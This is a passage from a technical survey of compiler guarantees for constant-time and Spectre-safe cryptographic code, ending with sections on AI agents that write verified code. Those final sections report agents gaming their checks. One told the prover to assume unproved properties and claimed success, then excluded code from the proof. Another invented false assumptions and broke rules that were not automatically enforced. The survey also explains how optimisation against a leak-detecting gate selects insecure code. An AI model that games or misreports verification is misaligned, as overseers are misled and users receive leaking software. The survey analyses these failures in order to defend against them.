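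CompCert's proof describes each run of a program as a trace of events, such as calls to library functions. Barthe's team added the outcome of each branch and the address of each memory access or called function to this trace. They did this for every language a program passes through on its way from C to assembly.

Requiring identical events from the compiled program would rule out most optimizations, so the team proved a condition on pairs of runs instead. For every public input p and any two secrets s and s′,

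if before(p, s) = before(p, s′), then after(p, s) = after(p, s′)

where "before" and "after" are the program's leakage before and after a pass. Each pass works on the output of the previous one, so if every pass meets the condition, the whole chain does.

A pass meets the condition if the new leakage depends only on the old leakage and on public facts, such as which instruction the program has reached. LLVM doesn't meet this condition when it compiles BearSSL's table lookup, because it adds a branch that reveals a secret index the original code didn't leak.

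The proof holds for any division of the inputs into public and secret, so the compiler needs no information about which data are secret. Programmers need to decide this only when they check that the source code is constant-time.

### Which passes were hard to prove

The original CompCert broke constant-time code. To compare two 64-bit numbers on a 32-bit processor, it compared the upper halves first and used a branch to skip the lower halves if they couldn't affect the result. It also added a branch when converting some integers to floating-point numbers. Barthe and colleagues replaced these branches with conditional moves, then proved the condition for 17 compiler passes.

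| Effect on the leakage | Passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Renumbering the steps of the program |
| Some events disappear | 5 | Reusing a value in a register instead of reading it from memory again |
| Addresses change | 2 | Giving local variables their places on the stack |
| Events change in another predictable way | 3 | Inlining a function |
| Some branch outcomes flip | 1 | Arranging the program's blocks in a line |

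For the first six passes, the team could reuse the existing proofs almost unchanged. Where a pass removes events, they had to show that the decision to remove them never depends on a secret. Where a pass changes addresses, they had to show that two runs with different secrets still lay out memory the same way.

The last pass, which puts blocks in order, was the least pleasant to prove. It may turn "if c then a else b" into "if not c then b else a" so that the likelier block comes next. This is harmless, but the proof has to reason about two runs of the old program and two of the new one at once.

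The extension took about half a person-year, compared with six for CompCert itself, and made the formal development 14% larger. The added work was this small only because CompCert already had a correctness proof to build on, which GCC and LLVM lack.

The result also has practical limits. It covers only x86, although CompCert supports three other processor families. The compiler rejects programs that use C's `switch` statement or pass whole structures to functions, and the team left two early or minor passes unproved. The leakage model omits variable-time instructions, so the proof would not cover a leak like the one from division in Kyber.

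The 1.45% slowdown is relative to the original CompCert, which already produced slower programs than GCC did at `-O1`. An implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 in Jasmin, which can use vector instructions, ran 20 times as fast as a C version compiled with CompCert. Code now compiled with GCC or Clang at a high optimization setting would therefore slow down by much more than 1.45% if it were compiled with the modified CompCert instead. The compiler options that Geimer and Maurice tested slow programs down much less, but they come with no proof.

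### Repairing leaks during compilation

A compiler that preserves constant time does not fix source code that already leaks. Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) built a version of CompCert that removes some of these leaks. The programmer marks the secrets in the source code, and an analysis tool finds everything that may depend on them. The compiler then replaces each secret-dependent branch with code that runs both sides and keeps the right result. If a loop has an early exit that depends on a secret, the new loop continues to the end and records where the original would have stopped. This would make the early-exit tag comparison close to the protected one.

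The team tested the system on a door opener that decrypts its commands on a RISC-V processor. Its decryption code called a multiplication function 144 times per block, and the function returned early if a secret-dependent number was zero. This happened in about 1 of every 256 calls, or roughly once every two decryptions.

After the repair, the standard deviation of the decryption time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 cycles. A static analysis using a simple processor model estimated between 64,100 and 105,600 cycles for the original version, while its shortest and longest estimates for the repaired version were both 200,100.

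Tests on the real processor still found timing differences for some inputs. The cache probably caused them, because the function also read tables at positions that depended on secret data. Ganz and colleagues changed the source so that each lookup touched every cache line of the table, and the differences disappeared. This change raised the simple model's estimate to 1,077,600 cycles, about ten times the original's longest time.

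These tests are the main evidence that FreeSBee works. The FreeSBee paper cites the CompCert proof for the later passes, but that proof covers x86 and FreeSBee targets RISC-V. A separate proof shows that part of the new repair step does not change what a program computes. This processor has multiplication instructions that finish early for some numbers, and FreeSBee does nothing about them.

### Protections against speculative execution

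Proving that a compiler preserves constant time doesn't show that it preserves defences against Spectre attacks, in which a processor leaks secrets while executing a wrongly predicted path. One such defence, *speculative load hardening*, uses a flag that is zero on the correct path and all ones after a wrong prediction. The program ORs each value it loads with the flag. This leaves the value unchanged on the correct path and replaces it with all ones on a wrong path, so the result reveals nothing about what the program read.

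In *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation*, Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) compiled a C function with this protection using GCC 12.3 at `-O1`, and GCC deleted the protection. The function updates the flag inside a branch that runs only if a condition is true, and the update sets the flag only if the same condition is false. The flag is therefore zero in any correct run, and the OR is redundant. Compilers delete final key wipes for the same reason.

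Switching optimization off doesn't guarantee safety either. In a second example, GCC at its lowest optimization setting copied a secret argument to the stack, as it does with all arguments. This added a memory access that could let a wrongly predicted path use the secret as a table index in place of the public one.

Even Jasmin's compiler, which preserves ordinary constant time, failed to protect secrets during speculative execution. To save memory, it lets two arrays share space if the program never needs both at once. A preprint of the same work shows how a wrongly predicted read from the second array could return a secret left over from the first.

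Arranz Olmos and colleagues then proved that a small compiler modelled on Jasmin's preserves protection against the basic form of Spectre. The proof covers nine passes, including the one that shares array space. For Jasmin itself, they made the source-code checker stricter instead. They could repair every program in Jasmin's cryptographic library to satisfy the new checks, with little effort and no loss of speed.

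*VellSSLH* (Priya, 2026) brings this kind of guarantee closer to ordinary C. Programmers label each input as public or secret, and the system finds values that are normally public but could hold a secret after a wrong prediction. Only these values need the flag, and only before they affect a branch, an address or a public result. The system adds this protection, then runs a checker on the program's LLVM IR. Priya proved that any program the checker accepts is safe under this model of speculation, given certain assumptions about how it runs.

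On 24 cryptographic operations, programs protected by VellSSLH took 4.03% less time on average than those protected by LLVM's own version of the technique. VellSSLH was clearly faster on 13 operations and clearly slower on eight. The cost compared with unprotected code varied widely:

| Operation | Slowdown compared with unprotected code |
|---|---|
| X25519 key agreement | 1.9% |
| Kyber, depending on the operation and key size | 16% to 22% |
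| Opening an encrypted message with Secretbox | 41% |

The proof covers the code only up to the IR, so LLVM's back end can still introduce a leak. Priya therefore compiled the programs with cmov conversion switched off, as Geimer and Maurice had done. A separate tool then searched the binaries for leaks up to a fixed depth. Eight passed, and the other 16 gave no result because they exceeded the tool's limits or contained instructions it couldn't model. Protecting and rechecking Kyber's decapsulation took about 18 minutes, which is acceptable for a release but too slow to repeat after every edit.

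Priya used AI tools to help write the software and repair the proofs. This doesn't weaken the theorems, because a proof assistant checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them. Several groups have applied the same idea to the work of AI agents.

### Proofs about code from automated search

Researchers combined open-ended search with verification before agents could write proofs. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) built CryptOpt, which makes random changes to assembly code for cryptographic arithmetic, times each version on the target processor and keeps the faster ones. A formally verified checker then proves that the result computes the same function as the original. CryptOpt found the fastest known code for the arithmetic behind Curve25519 and Bitcoin's signatures on some recent Intel processors.

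CryptOpt's timing protection comes from limiting what its optimizer can write, not from its equivalence proof, which concerns outputs. The search produces only straight-line code, without branches, so it can't introduce an early exit.

The agent that Ye and colleagues tested has no such limit, as long as it proves that the new function equals the old one. Lean checks each proof in a fresh copy of the code, so the agent can't cheat by changing the original function or adding its own assumptions.

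None of this restricts timing. Ye and colleagues even describe a general way to make a function faster for selected inputs without losing the proof. If g is a fast function that is correct only for inputs with some property P, the agent can use

h(x) = g(x) if P(x), otherwise f(x)

where f is the original. The new function h equals f for every input, so the proof succeeds. But h is fast exactly when P(x) holds, so its running time reveals whether the input has that property. This is useful for sorting a list and dangerous if x is a key.

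They suggest that future proofs could also cover how much computation a program uses, by having each function return that amount along with its result. Proving that the new version never uses more computation than the old one would not protect secrets, though. The early-exit tag comparison would pass, because it never compares more bytes than the protected one. The proof would have to show that the amount of computation is the same for any two secrets, as the constant-time definition requires.

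In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) avoided the risk of new leaks in the source by not letting their agent change the executable code. Their system, CryptoProver, writes proofs for existing Rust libraries. It verified curve25519-dalek, which the messaging app Signal uses, in 11.4 hours and for $467 in model fees. People had supplied the top-level specifications, the basic mathematical facts and the order of the work. The library's developers reported that their own proof took three people five months, but that time included producing much of what CryptoProver was given at the start.

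The researchers state that their result doesn't cover constant-time execution. A user of the library knows that it computes the right function, but still relies on its programmers and the Rust compiler to keep its execution constant-time.

### A timing test as a gate

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, added a check for timing. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 76,000 lines of security software, including encryption, post-quantum key exchange and several network protocols, in SPARK, a language designed for verification. An automatic prover showed that the code was free of errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds accesses. For a few components, including AES and X25519, it also proved that the code computes the right function.

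These proofs don't cover timing, and Philipp notes that an agent can't be expected to achieve a property it gets no feedback on. The system therefore also ran TIMECOP and dudect, and the agent's code had to pass these checks. The paper lists a constant-time result for AES, the Curve25519 algorithms and two post-quantum key-exchange schemes, which it describes as "validated", never as proven. It lists no such result for the signature scheme ML-DSA.

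Unlike the proofs, the gate can catch a leak that the compiler added, because TIMECOP and dudect run the compiled program. The proofs apply only to the source of a SPARK program, which then goes through GCC's unverified back end.

Tests also caught functional errors that the proofs had missed. In the code for SSH, a protocol for remote logins, the agent swapped two fields when deriving session keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification included the order of the fields. A test revealed the mistake when the program couldn't exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH.

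Two key-exchange schemes and the SSH prototype took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp estimates that verification by hand would have taken 20 to 40 times as much human time, but the estimate comes from a single comparison with a junior developer.

### Proof and gate compared

| Method | Example | What acceptance guarantees about timing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
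| Proof about the compiler | Barthe and colleagues | Constant-time source code stays constant-time in x86 assembly, within the leakage model | Half a person-year on top of an existing proof, and slower programs |
| Checker proved reliable | Priya | The accepted IR is safe under a model of speculation | Minutes of analysis, and some rejected programs |
| Proof of equal outputs | Ye and colleagues | Nothing | A new proof for each rewrite |
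| Test used as a gate | Philipp | The tools found no leak in the runs they tried | A test for each function, repeated after each change |

If a compiler has a fixed set of passes, researchers can prove once that it preserves a property, and the proof covers every program. An agent has no fixed passes, so each patch needs its own check, which a gate can run with existing tools.

VellSSLH's checker, in the second row, is a gate that accepts or rejects each program automatically, and its acceptance covers every run in its model, not just the ones a tester tried. A checker of this kind could vet an agent's patch just as it would a programmer's. It would reject some safe patches, which would reduce speed but not security.

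### How a gate becomes a target

Once a security check determines which versions are kept, it is part of the objective. A search that rewards speed will then favour the fastest versions that pass, including any insecure ones whose flaws the check misses.

Suppose an agent produces 100 faster versions of a function, half of which leak, and the gate catches 90% of the leaking ones. The 50 safe versions pass, along with five that leak. The system then picks the fastest of these 55. If leaking versions tend to be faster because they skip work, the pick is likely to be one of the five, whereas a random pick would leak only about 9% of the time. A gate that catches 90% of leaking versions may therefore do little to keep leaks out of the final result, and a longer search makes this worse.

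Feedback adds a second problem, because an agent that sees why its patch failed can keep changing the patch until the error is no longer reported. It can do this by removing the fault or by hiding it, and either satisfies the objective.

Some agents asked to prove properties of code have avoided proving them. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some properties of its key-exchange code, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After it was instructed not to do this, it excluded code from the proof in many places instead. An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had completed 97.1% of its proofs, but an audit found that 11 of them relied on assumptions the agent had invented, ten of which were false.

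The CryptoProver case suggests that automatic checks preserve a property more reliably than instructions do. The agent had three rules, but an automatic check enforced only one, which forbade changing the specification. The agent followed that rule for all 451 rounds of work but broke the other two, which appeared only in its instructions. Sun, Fong and colleagues then added automatic checks for both, along with several others, but they warn that such checks stop only the kinds of failure somebody has thought of.

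These cases involved proofs of correctness, where the cheating left visible traces in the code. A timing leak that a gate misses leaves no such trace, so two precautions seem especially worthwhile. One is to keep the gate and its settings where the agent can't change them, as Ye and colleagues and Sun, Fong and colleagues did. The other is to hold back a second check that works differently and run it only on the final version, so that the agent gets no feedback from it and the search can't adapt to its weaknesses. When their agents translated programs into Lean, Ye and colleagues similarly measured each finished translation once, on tests that no agent had seen.

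A proof of constant time would be much harder to get around, provided the agent can't alter the statement being proved. The agent could still change anything the leakage model doesn't cover. For example, if the model covers only branches and addresses, a faster version that uses a variable-time instruction on a secret could still be proved constant-time.
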